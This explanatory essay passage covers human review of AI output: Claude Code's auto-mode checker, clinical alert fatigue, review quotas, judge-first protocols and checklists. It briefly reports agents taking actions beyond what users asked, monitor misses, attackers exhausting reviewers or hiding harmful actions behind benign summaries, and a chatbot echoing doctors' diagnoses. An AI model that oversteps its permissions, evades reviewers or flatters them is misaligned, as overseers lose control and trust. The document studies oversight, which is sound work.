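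Auto mode also relies on another AI to do the checking, and that AI makes mistakes. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, the checking model let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation requests do not keep people safe, but he points to the 11% that auto mode missed and wants more independent confirmation that it resists attacks.

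Experienced users seem to have moved away from approving every step before auto mode became the default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each step, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong.

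That is plausible, and it suggests that approvals can fall without oversight falling, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others were because the user had already received enough help.

### Alert fatigue in clinics

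Similarly, clinicians respond less to software warnings about drug interactions and reminders to offer a test when they receive too many, a problem called *alert fatigue*. The number of messages may matter less than how many tell the clinician something new.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders. Typically, more than a quarter of these repeated a reminder the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians who received more than the median number of reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the others. After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower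 acceptance rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10% drop.

Clinicians with more patients or more visits a year accepted reminders about as often as the others, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not fall steadily over time. Both results are evidence against the simple explanation that busy people wear out, although annual totals are a crude measure of workload, since a part-time doctor can have very busy days. Still, the findings suggest that a team should remove repeated and pointless checks before it limits the number of cases. They can't show that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right decision.

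Removing pointless alerts seems to do little harm. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital, and a quarter replied. Among respondents who prescribed, 81% found the number of alerts excessive and 55% sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them. The hospital then dropped two kinds of alert, one only noting that a drug was powerful and one about lower payments for prescriptions of seven or more drugs. This removed about 13,000 interruptions a month. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, prescriptions of powerful drugs did not rise sharply, and the researchers saw no resulting harm to patients. They did not measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which was the purpose of the change.

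### Time pressure

Reviewing fewer items leaves more time for each, but the evidence that extra time helps people resist wrong AI advice is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with an AI system's estimates shown. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

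The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been correct without AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, so time pressure did not make these errors more frequent.

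When experts gave in to wrong advice, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Experts also relied on the AI more under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their reliance averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5.

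With only 19 such errors in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in frequency. No experts repeated the task without AI, so some might have changed their answers anyway. A ten-second countdown also differs from a queue that lasts all day. The AI was useful overall, turning 29 wrong answers into right ones and bringing the average estimate closer to the truth. The result supports giving people enough time, but it doesn't show that a longer review always catches more errors.

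### When reviewing less catches more

An invented insurance team shows what a limit can gain and when it fails. Six reviewers check decisions on claims that an AI system has drafted. Each of them has 300 minutes a day for this, which gives the team 1,800 minutes. Every day 900 drafts arrive, of which 36 are wrong. Suppose that a two-minute look catches 30% of the wrong drafts and a six-minute review catches 80%. The team could spend its 1,800 minutes in any of these ways:

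| Plan | Drafts reviewed | Wrong drafts among them | Detection rate | Wrong drafts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on every draft | 900 | 36 | 30% | 10.8 |
| Six minutes on a random third | 300 | 12 | 80% | 9.6 |
| Six minutes on a third chosen by risk | 300 | 27 | 80% | 21.6 |

Careful review of a random third catches slightly fewer errors than a quick look at everything. The gain comes from knowing where the errors are likely to be. To find out how good the choice has to be, let *s* be the share of all wrong drafts that end up in the chosen third. Careful review of that third is better when

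36 × *s* × 0.8 > 36 × 0.3

The 36 cancels, leaving *s* > 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%. The chosen third must therefore hold more than 37.5% of the errors, or at least 14 of the 36. A random third holds about 33%, which is slightly too few.

The break-even point depends on the two detection rates, and a real team would have to estimate both. If a six-minute review caught only 60% of errors, the chosen third would need to contain more than half of all errors. If the quick look got worse over the day and caught only 20%, the break-even point would fall to 25%, and even reviewing a random third for six minutes each would catch more errors than a quick look at everything.

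The drawback of the limit is that 600 drafts go out unread each day, and nine of them are wrong. The team still lets through fewer wrong decisions in total, about 14 instead of 25, but a customer who receives one of the nine may reasonably ask why nobody read it.

Detection rates in the example stay constant all day, but Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose attention declines. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 items, after which the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each item until it reaches 20%, at about the 65th. When an automatic filter sent this reviewer all 125 actions in a test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% and let the rest run, 42% got through. Sending too few also let more dangerous actions through, because the filter itself missed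 them. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that attention fades in this way. The simulation makes the reasoning precise, but employers can't use it to determine how many items a real reviewer can handle.

### Sorting by harm and reversibility

A team can sort its work by asking two questions about each kind of output: how much harm would a mistake do, and could someone undo it in time? Anthropic's auto mode uses a version of this. Reading and searching files needs no check because it changes nothing. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, since developers can look at them later and reverse them. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the checking model. For the insurance team, the sorting might look like this:

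| Kind of draft | If it is wrong | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a claim for urgent treatment | Serious harm that is hard to put right | Reviews every one |
| Pays a very large sum | A big loss that may be hard to recover | Reviews every one |
| Pays a small claim in full | A small loss | Reviews a random sample |
| Asks the customer for a missing document | A short delay that one message corrects | Reviews a random sample |

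Sorting drafts by harm can give different results from sorting them by the chance of error. Suppose 12 of the 36 wrong drafts would each do ten units of harm and the other 24 would each do one, for a total of 144. If the chosen third contains the 12 serious errors and none of the others, careful review catches 9.6 errors, fewer than the 10.8 caught by a quick look at everything, but it prevents 96 units of harm, compared with 43 for the quick look. The break-even rule still works if the team counts harm rather than errors, because the chosen third then holds 83% of the total harm.

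To judge the chance of error, the team can list the mistakes it found over the past few months and see where they cluster, perhaps in new products or in claims with missing papers. An AI system's confidence score is useful only if past errors were more common in drafts with low scores.

The category for the most severe alerts has to stay small. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues, in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe drug warnings where the software sorted them by severity, and 34% where it did not. The 100% rate suggests prescribers may have been unable to override those warnings, so it may not measure attention. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital whose software classed 38,409 alerts as "very severe" over about three years,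 of which prescribers overrode 88.2%. One combination of blood thinners accounted for about half of the alerts, so correcting one rule might have removed thousands of interruptions.

Sorting actions in advance can also let more unwanted ones through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated AI agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who approved or refused each action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but their blocking rate for the unwanted actions was about 20 percentage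 points lower.

People in that group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions that the agent asked about, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. The reason isn't clear, though having set rules may have made them feel protected. The decisions took only about two minutes in total, too short for anyone to tire, so the experiment doesn't test whether a lighter load helps people at the end of a long day. It does show that fewer requests will not improve review by themselves. A team should set firm rules for what the AI may do without asking and what it may never do, and make sure that reviewers spend the time they save on the remaining requests.

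### Setting the limit and handling the rest

None of these studies establishes how many items a person can safely review in a day. In a British study described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. But those figures are self-reported, and an alert takes much less time to review than an insurance decision.

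A team can base the limit on how long a careful review takes. If the insurance team needs six minutes per draft and each person has 300 minutes for reviewing, the limit is 50 drafts per person. The team should time ordinary cases, with someone reading the original documents, because the fastest reviewer's time would set the limit too high. Difficult cases should count as two or three drafts, or people will have a reason to pick the easy ones. The limit must also cover informal requests to look something over, or those requests will fill the time the limit frees.

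Some of the 50 places should go to drafts that the sorting left out. If each reviewer gives up five places, the team reviews 270 risky drafts and a random 30 of the remaining 630. If this moves one wrong draft out of the risky group, the team catches about 21.2 errors a day instead of 21.6, but it learns whether the sorting works. Over 20 working days, it samples 600 low-risk drafts and should find about eight errors. If it finds 20, the low-risk group contains more errors than the team thought, and some of its drafts belong in the risky group. The sample has to be random because drafts that reviewers pick themselves are a poor guide to the rest.

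The team also needs to decide in advance what happens when everyone has reached the limit. High-harm drafts should wait for the next day or go to a trained colleague with time to spare. Low-harm drafts can go out with only the random sample checked, if the law and the company's contracts allow it. If urgent drafts can't wait, a named manager should choose which other work to drop. For AI agents, the simplest rule is to start no new tasks until someone has reviewed the finished ones. Without such a rule, people will probably keep up by spending less time on each item.

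A sudden flood of review requests is a reason to stop the queue and find out where they come from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attackers to wear reviewers down or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. A system that releases everything unread once reviewers reach their limit would make such an attack easier.

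### Signs that the limit is failing

Near-total approval is the best-known warning sign, but it is hard to interpret unless the team knows roughly how much of the output is wrong. For the insurance team, perfect reviewers would approve 96% of all drafts. Reviewers who caught only 30% of the errors, and never rejected a sound draft, would approve 98.8%. That difference is easy to miss in a monthly report but clearer among the 300 risky drafts, 9% of which are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of those errors should approve about 93% of the drafts, so a rise to 99% would mean either the AI had improved or people had stopped reading. A second reviewer can find out which by checking a few dozen approved drafts. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest treating a shift in acceptance rates as a possible sign of fatigue.

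Shrinking time per item is often easier to see. If people with 50 drafts and 300 minutes regularly finish in 150, they are spending three minutes on each draft instead of six, and the team can no longer assume that they catch 80% of the errors. Comparing the first hour of a session with the last, and difficult cases with easy ones, also helps. Reviewers get faster as they learn, so a gradual fall in time per item over months may be harmless. A fall within each afternoon, or equal time on a simple payment and a disputed refusal, is more worrying.

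People who have to approve more than they can read may also find ways around the process. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. In an office, reviewers might approve drafts in bulk or mark risky cases as routine to clear them faster. If this happens, the team should look at the volume of reviews before blaming the reviewers.

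## Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Even with a reasonable workload, reviewers who read the AI's answer first may spend their time finding reasons to agree with it. A team can instead have them look at the case and commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's. In some experiments this made people less likely to follow wrong advice. It rarely made them more accurate overall, because people who have already made up their minds also reject good advice.

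### Anchoring

The order matters because of *anchoring*, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first figure or answer they see. A pathologist who reads the AI's estimate of 40% tumour cells before looking at a tissue image may start at 40 and adjust from there, instead of estimating from the image. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, experts shifted their tumour cell estimates, on average, about halfway towards the AI's.

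Moving halfway can help when the expert and the AI are about equally accurate and make different errors, because the midpoint will usually be closer to the truth than a typical estimate from either. But the AI's answer also pulls people towards it when it is wrong, and a reviewer who didn't form their own view first can't tell how far they have moved.

Anchoring also makes a reviewer's agreement less informative. When two people reach the same verdict independently, each verdict is evidence that the other is right. A reviewer who has already read the AI's verdict may only be repeating it, in which case their approval adds little evidence that the AI is right.

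Some professionals judge the case first without being told to. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically described working out possible diagnoses themselves and then checking them with a chatbot. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

### The protocol

The AI should produce its answer before the reviewer starts, and the software should hide that answer until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. If the AI works second and can read the reviewer's verdict, it may just agree. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which some doctors gave a chatbot their own diagnoses along with the case. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to analyse the case independently first, but its list of diagnoses still included all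 three of the doctor's in 48% of a sample of these cases. The figure was only 3% when the chatbot had not seen a doctor's diagnoses and its list was compared with those of a doctor who had worked alone on the same case.

The reviewer then reads the original material and records a verdict, the main reason for it and how sure they are. The verdict has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "Refuse, because the policy had lapsed" rather than "needs care". Writing a whole report in advance to compare with the AI's is impractical, but a reviewer can note two or three facts that a correct report must contain. For the billing program that ignored refunds, one such fact would have been the correct balance after a refund. The software should lock this first entry against later changes.

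The reviewer then compares their answer with the AI's. If the answers agree, the case can usually go ahead. If they disagree, the reviewer needs a rule for choosing between them, because otherwise the choice may depend on how confident the reviewer feels. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI system. The surer people had been of their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (an odds ratio of 0.58 on a five-point scale of confidence), even after the analysis accounted for who was right. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own first judgement, but also one in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate despite strong disagreement.

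When the reviewer and the AI disagree, a workable rule is for the reviewer to go back to the original material and name the fact that decides the question. If there is no such fact, a colleague who has seen neither verdict decides high-stakes cases, and in other cases the team takes whichever option is easier to undo. This rule is a suggestion that the experiments described below did not test, because participants could settle disagreements however they liked.

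### Answers hidden, delayed or given on request

Judging first is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, a design or rule that makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. The idea came from medicine, where doctors use techniques such as a required pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online.

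Participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others worked under one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they saw it only if they clicked a button.

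When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. They picked the correct ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% with the forcing designs. People without the AI picked it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing removed only part of the harm from wrong advice.

Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly either, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute. A team that can't change its software to record a first verdict might get some of the same effect from a delay, if people use the time to look at the case.

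Showing the AI's answer only on request has a weakness, which is clearer in a second set of experiments. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right for 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest.

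They pressed the key for about 27% of those pairs. They followed advice they had asked for more often than advice that appeared automatically, probably because they had asked when they were unsure. By not looking, they avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed correct advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Overall they did no better or worse than with immediate advice.

Experienced clinicians seem to choose to judge a case before consulting AI. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on detecting skin cancer, some of them described turning to AI only when they were still unsure after their own assessment. This saves time, but the AI can't correct a mistake the clinician feels certain about.

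In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar it judged the two faces to be. They asked for the score in about 13% of cases, apparently when they doubted the verdict. In those cases they were more likely to reject the verdict and more often wrong. The score didn't explain the verdict, so they couldn't use it to tell whether their doubts were justified.

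### Advice only when the reviewer and the AI disagree

The third face-matching experiment came closest to the full protocol. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs of faces without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict shown from the start, and 40 in which they answered first. In that last condition, they saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their answer.

Accuracy was about 93.2% when people judged first and 92.3% when they saw the AI's verdict from the start, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it about 38% of the time if they had judged first and about 28% if they had seen its verdict from the start. When the AI was right, they ended up disagreeing with it about 4% of the time if they had judged first and about 6% if they had seen its verdict from the start. Both differences were the opposite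 of what judging first was expected to produce.

The 38% has two parts. In 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person's first answer was wrong in the same way, so they saw no disagreement and didn't look again. In another 12%, the person was right at first but switched to the wrong answer after learning that the AI disagreed. There was also little anchoring to remove, since people made the AI's mistake 26% of the time without seeing its answer and 28% of the time with it.

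Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In this experiment, overreliance fell only if one leaves out the cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake. A real team can't leave those cases out, because it doesn't know which they are. Each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each condition, and the participants were not professional identity checkers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other work. But any team that rechecks only disagreements will miss the errors its reviewers share with the AI, so a colleague should also check some of the agreements.

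When the AI contradicted them, people responded somewhat sensibly. They kept 84% of their first answers that were right and 41% of those that were wrong. Keeping those wrong answers still meant rejecting a lot of good advice, and people who accepted correct advice were no more confident in their final answer than people who were making a mistake.

### Partial explanations and selective advice

Some designs show only part of what the AI has produced and leave the rest to the reviewer. A partial explanation might list the documents the AI relied on, so the reviewer has to work out how they support its answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier research in which partial explanations reduced overreliance less than full ones did. Showing people less therefore doesn't guarantee that they will think harder, and it may make flaws in the AI's reasoning harder to notice.

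A different approach is to show the AI's advice only where it is likely to be right. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with severe breathing trouble. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD (a chronic lung disease), or any combination of them, and each condition needed its own treatment. The AI gave a separate prediction for each condition.

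Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For half of the clinicians, the system withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to them. These are the results for the predictions that were wrong, or that the system would have withheld:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
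| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to roughly the level without AI. It did not reduce missed treatments, which were as common as when clinicians saw the wrong prediction. The clinicians had all ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some nevertheless took a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions whose predictions they could see.

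Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group also had more physicians and more older people, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment gave selective advice unusually favourable conditions. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which of the AI's predictions to withhold, so about 89% of those withheld were wrong. A workplace system would have to rely on something like its own confidence scores, and would withhold some correct predictions and show some wrong ones. If a team uses selective advice anyway, the reviewer should have to record "present" or "absent" for each item the AI left blank before moving on.

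### What judging first costs

Everett and her colleagues compared the two orders with 70 doctors who worked on written cases based on real patients. One group used a chatbot from the start. The other answered first, then saw the chatbot's analysis and how it compared with their own. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave the first group an average of 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, the group that used the chatbot from the start scored almost nine percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference.

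The chatbot alone scored 87% on these cases, while doctors without it scored 75%. In such a test, there is little benefit in protecting a doctor's judgement from a stronger adviser. The trial is a poor guide to what happens when the adviser is often wrong, but it is a reason to be wary of judging first where the AI is clearly better than the reviewer.

Judging first also took longer. Doctors who saw the AI first spent an average of 631 seconds on a case, while those who answered first spent 688. When the researchers left out six people who had not followed the instructions on every case, the answer-first average rose to 723 seconds. That is 92 seconds, or about 15%, longer than the AI-first average, which would noticeably lower a daily limit on reviews.

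People may also dislike the extra steps. Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva says in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, that professionals in fields like medicine and law may tolerate the extra steps, but that people usually abandon systems that demand mental effort for routine decisions.

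The benefit is also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants into two halves by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both halves find the right ingredient, but only the higher-scoring half became significantly better at the whole task. Their fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the lower-scoring half. The higher-scoring half also liked the forcing designs less than ordinary advice, while the lower-scoring half showed no such preference.

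A manager shouldn't use this result to decide who needs the protocol, because the differences come from one short online task and related research suggests a different pattern. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI system was wrong and unsure, a certain kind of explanation reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high need for cognition.

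### When the protocol pays

A simple calculation can weigh the errors that judging first prevents against those it causes. Let *a* be the share of AI answers that are right. Let *g* be the fall in overreliance, meaning how much less often reviewers accept a wrong answer when they judge first. Let *l* be the rise in underreliance, meaning how much more often they reject a right one. If accepting a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as rejecting a right one, judging first helps when

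(1 − *a*) × *g* × *k* > *a* × *l*

The left side is the harm avoided per case, and the right side is the harm added. Because the AI usually gives far more right answers than wrong ones, a small rise in underreliance can cancel out a large fall in overreliance.

Suppose that the AI is right 80% of the time, that judging first cuts the acceptance of wrong answers by 30 percentage points, and that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Among 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong, and reviewers accept 60 fewer of them. The protocol reduces total harm as long as reviewers reject fewer than 60 extra answers out of the 800 that are right, so *l*, the increase in the share of right answers rejected, must be below 60 ÷ 800, or 0.075.

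If the AI is right 96% of the time, only 40 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and the same 30-point improvement prevents 12 mistakes. Reviewers can then wrongly reject at most 12 more of the 960 correct answers, so the limit is 0.0125. That is one-sixth of the limit when the AI is right 80% of the time.

This can change when one kind of error is worse than the other. If *l* were 0.05 with the more accurate AI, judging first would do more harm than good if wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were equally bad, but it would be worthwhile once a wrong acceptance was more than four times as bad as a wrong rejection. That could easily be true of a dangerous prescription, but it is less likely for a meeting summary, where rejecting a good draft wastes about as much time as correcting a bad one.

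The meal experiment was close to break-even. There *a* was 0.75 and *g* was 0.16, so with both kinds of error weighted equally, *l* could be at most about 0.053. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time under the forcing designs. *l* was therefore roughly 0.05, which is consistent with the lack of any overall gain. In the third face-matching experiment *g* was negative, so the formula's usual trade-off did not arise.

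The formula doesn't account for time. If judging first adds a minute and a half to each case, 1,000 cases take 25 more hours. That is 25 minutes for each wrong acceptance prevented with the less accurate AI, and just over two hours with the more accurate one. A team short of time might prevent more errors by using those hours on its riskiest cases.

### Which cases deserve it

The formula should use the AI's accuracy on the cases being judged, since an AI system that is right 96% of the time overall may be much less accurate on some of them. Of the third of drafts that the insurance team had flagged as risky, 9% were wrong, so the limit on *l* for those drafts would be almost 0.03 instead of 0.0125.

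The protocol suits cases in which a mistake would do serious harm, the AI is wrong fairly often, and the reviewer can reach a sound verdict from the original material in a few minutes. A disputed refusal of a claim may qualify. A small, reversible payment probably does not, and neither does a task like face matching, in which people make more mistakes than the software. For long work such as a new program, judging everything first would mean repeating much of the job, so the reviewer should decide beforehand only what the few most important results should be.

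Teams can also occasionally judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, as practice. Noessel, in *Over-reliance and deskilling*, describes a redesign of an IBM system that highlights possible defects in photographs of bridges and tunnels. The system would sometimes ask engineers to find and classify the defects themselves before showing them the AI's findings. Comparing the two could reveal defects that the engineers or the AI had missed and show the engineers what to practise. This is a designer's proposal without test results, but it would address the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, with much less work than judging every case first.

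### How staff come to fake the first judgement

A first judgement takes effort, and a reviewer who disagrees with the AI has to do more work to settle the case, while one who agrees is finished. If managers also treat every changed verdict as the reviewer's mistake, reviewers will soon learn that it is safest to guess what the AI will say and give that as their first verdict.

The easiest way to fake a first judgment is to copy the AI's verdict from another window. Someone in a hurry may enter "approve" for everything and make the real decision after the answer appears. A vague entry such as "mostly fine, check details" is compatible with any answer. Reviewers may also paste the case into a different chatbot and enter its verdict as their own. The team is then comparing two AI systems and may believe that a person has checked both. People can do all of this without bad intentions. In the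 trial by Everett and colleagues, all six doctors who departed from the instructions were in the group that had to answer first, even though a researcher was there to help.

The records can partly show whether reviewers judged a case before seeing the AI's answer. Independent first verdicts should match the AI's much more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In the third face-matching experiment, people's first answers matched 89% of the AI's right verdicts and 26% of its wrong ones. If a reviewer's first verdicts match nearly all of the AI's answers, including those that later prove wrong, the reviewer has probably seen them in advance. But the reviewer may simply tend to make the same mistakes as the AI, so the manager should ask before assuming anything. Other signs are first verdicts entered within seconds of opening a long file and reasons that repeat the AI's wording.

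Hiding the AI's answer properly and locking the reviewer's first entry will stop the simplest kinds of copying. Reviewers also need to know that nobody will hold an honest first mistake against them. If they still fake their first judgements, the team is probably asking for too many, and should ask for them only on the cases where a wrong approval would do the most harm.

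## Pauses, checklists and reflection routines

Judging every case first takes too long for most work, so reviewers will usually read the AI's answer before they have one of their own. They can still question it before they accept it, and at the end of the week they can look back at what they missed. Most routines for doing this come from medicine or management research, and only some of the evidence involves AI output:

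| Routine | What the reviewer does | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Listing assumptions | Picks a step in the AI's plan, writes down what it takes for granted and checks whether that is true | An experiment with AI plans |
| Asking what would change the answer | Picks the most important step or fact and works out what would follow if it were wrong | The same experiment |
| One counterargument | Stops before accepting, writes the best reason the answer may be wrong and looks for evidence of it | Borrowed from medicine and group decision-making |
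| Checklist of known errors | Looks for each kind of mistake the AI system has made before | Borrowed, though an AI experiment shows which errors people miss |
| Written reason | Names the fact that decided the case | Partly tested: an AI experiment added work to rejecting, but not to accepting |
| Weekly review | Works out how errors got through and changes a rule or checklist | Borrowed from hospitals |

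### Questions about the AI's plan

AI tools often show a plan before the finished work, and a mistake in the plan can carry over into that work. An online experiment in July and August 2025 tested whether questions about the plan help people notice such mistakes. Its 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or steps unrelated to the task. The drafts followed the plans, including their errors.

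Participants rated how ready the work was, did their group's exercise, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. One group of 45 had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed, either by picking a suggested answer or by writing their own. A group of 50 had to name the most critical step and say how the result might change if that step failed or were different. Another 59 people did both exercises, and 60 did neither and clicked a button to proceed.

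The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone accepted work with a planted error. This happened least often in the assumptions group and most often in the what-if group, and only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that listing assumptions reduces overreliance, but neither the assumptions group nor the group that did both exercises did significantly better than the people who just clicked the button.

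A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the unadjusted results. In it, accuracy was 33% in the assumptions group, 52% among people with no exercise and 58% in the what-if group, although the assumptions group was the most accurate before adjustment. People also appeared to judge the faulty plans more accurately than the sound ones, which again reverses the unadjusted results. The analysis may have counted right judgements as wrong and wrong ones as right. If so, the true figures would be 67%, 48% and 42%, and listing assumptions would look clearly useful. However, the researchers present the figures as accuracy, so the exercise is promising but not proven.

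Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, even though the combination did not measurably reduce overreliance. The groups did not differ significantly in how much critical thinking they reported or in overall workload.

The researchers also interviewed 12 other people, half of whom preferred the assumptions exercise. One had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking, but when asked about assumptions, noticed that the AI had relied on information it did not have. Another said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

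To use the exercise at work, a reviewer can pick the step that most of the result depends on, complete the sentence "This only works if ...", and check that condition in the original material. This is harder than in the experiment, where participants could choose from suggested answers. The reviewer also needs to look at the finished work, because a real agent may depart from its plan.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

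Accepting an AI answer often takes one click, while rejecting it may mean explaining the fault, correcting it or waiting for another attempt. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 people recruited online. Each person looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but actually prepared by the researchers, and the person had to say whether it was correct. Half only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right ones.

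The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. People who had to enter the right figure missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to object, whether or not an objection was warranted. In signal detection terms, it raised their criterion. This may be acceptable for meeting summaries, where needless objections waste time, but it is dangerous for prescriptions, where a missed error can hurt someone.

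Where missed errors are the greater danger, accepting an AI answer should take about as much effort as rejecting it. This is an inference from the experiment by Beck and colleagues, who did not test a version in which accepting took extra work. They suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the rejected ones, so that reviewers do the same amount of work whether they accept or reject an answer.

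A team can make rejecting easier by letting reviewers send a doubtful case to a colleague with a short note on the problem. It can also make accepting harder by asking reviewers to state the fact that decided the case. The emissions task, for example, could have required everyone to enter the figure they found in the table, whether or not it matched the AI's. If a written reason takes 30 seconds, giving reasons for 50 drafts a day would take a reviewer 25 minutes, enough time for about four careful reviews. It therefore makes sense to require written reasons only where a mistake would do serious harm.

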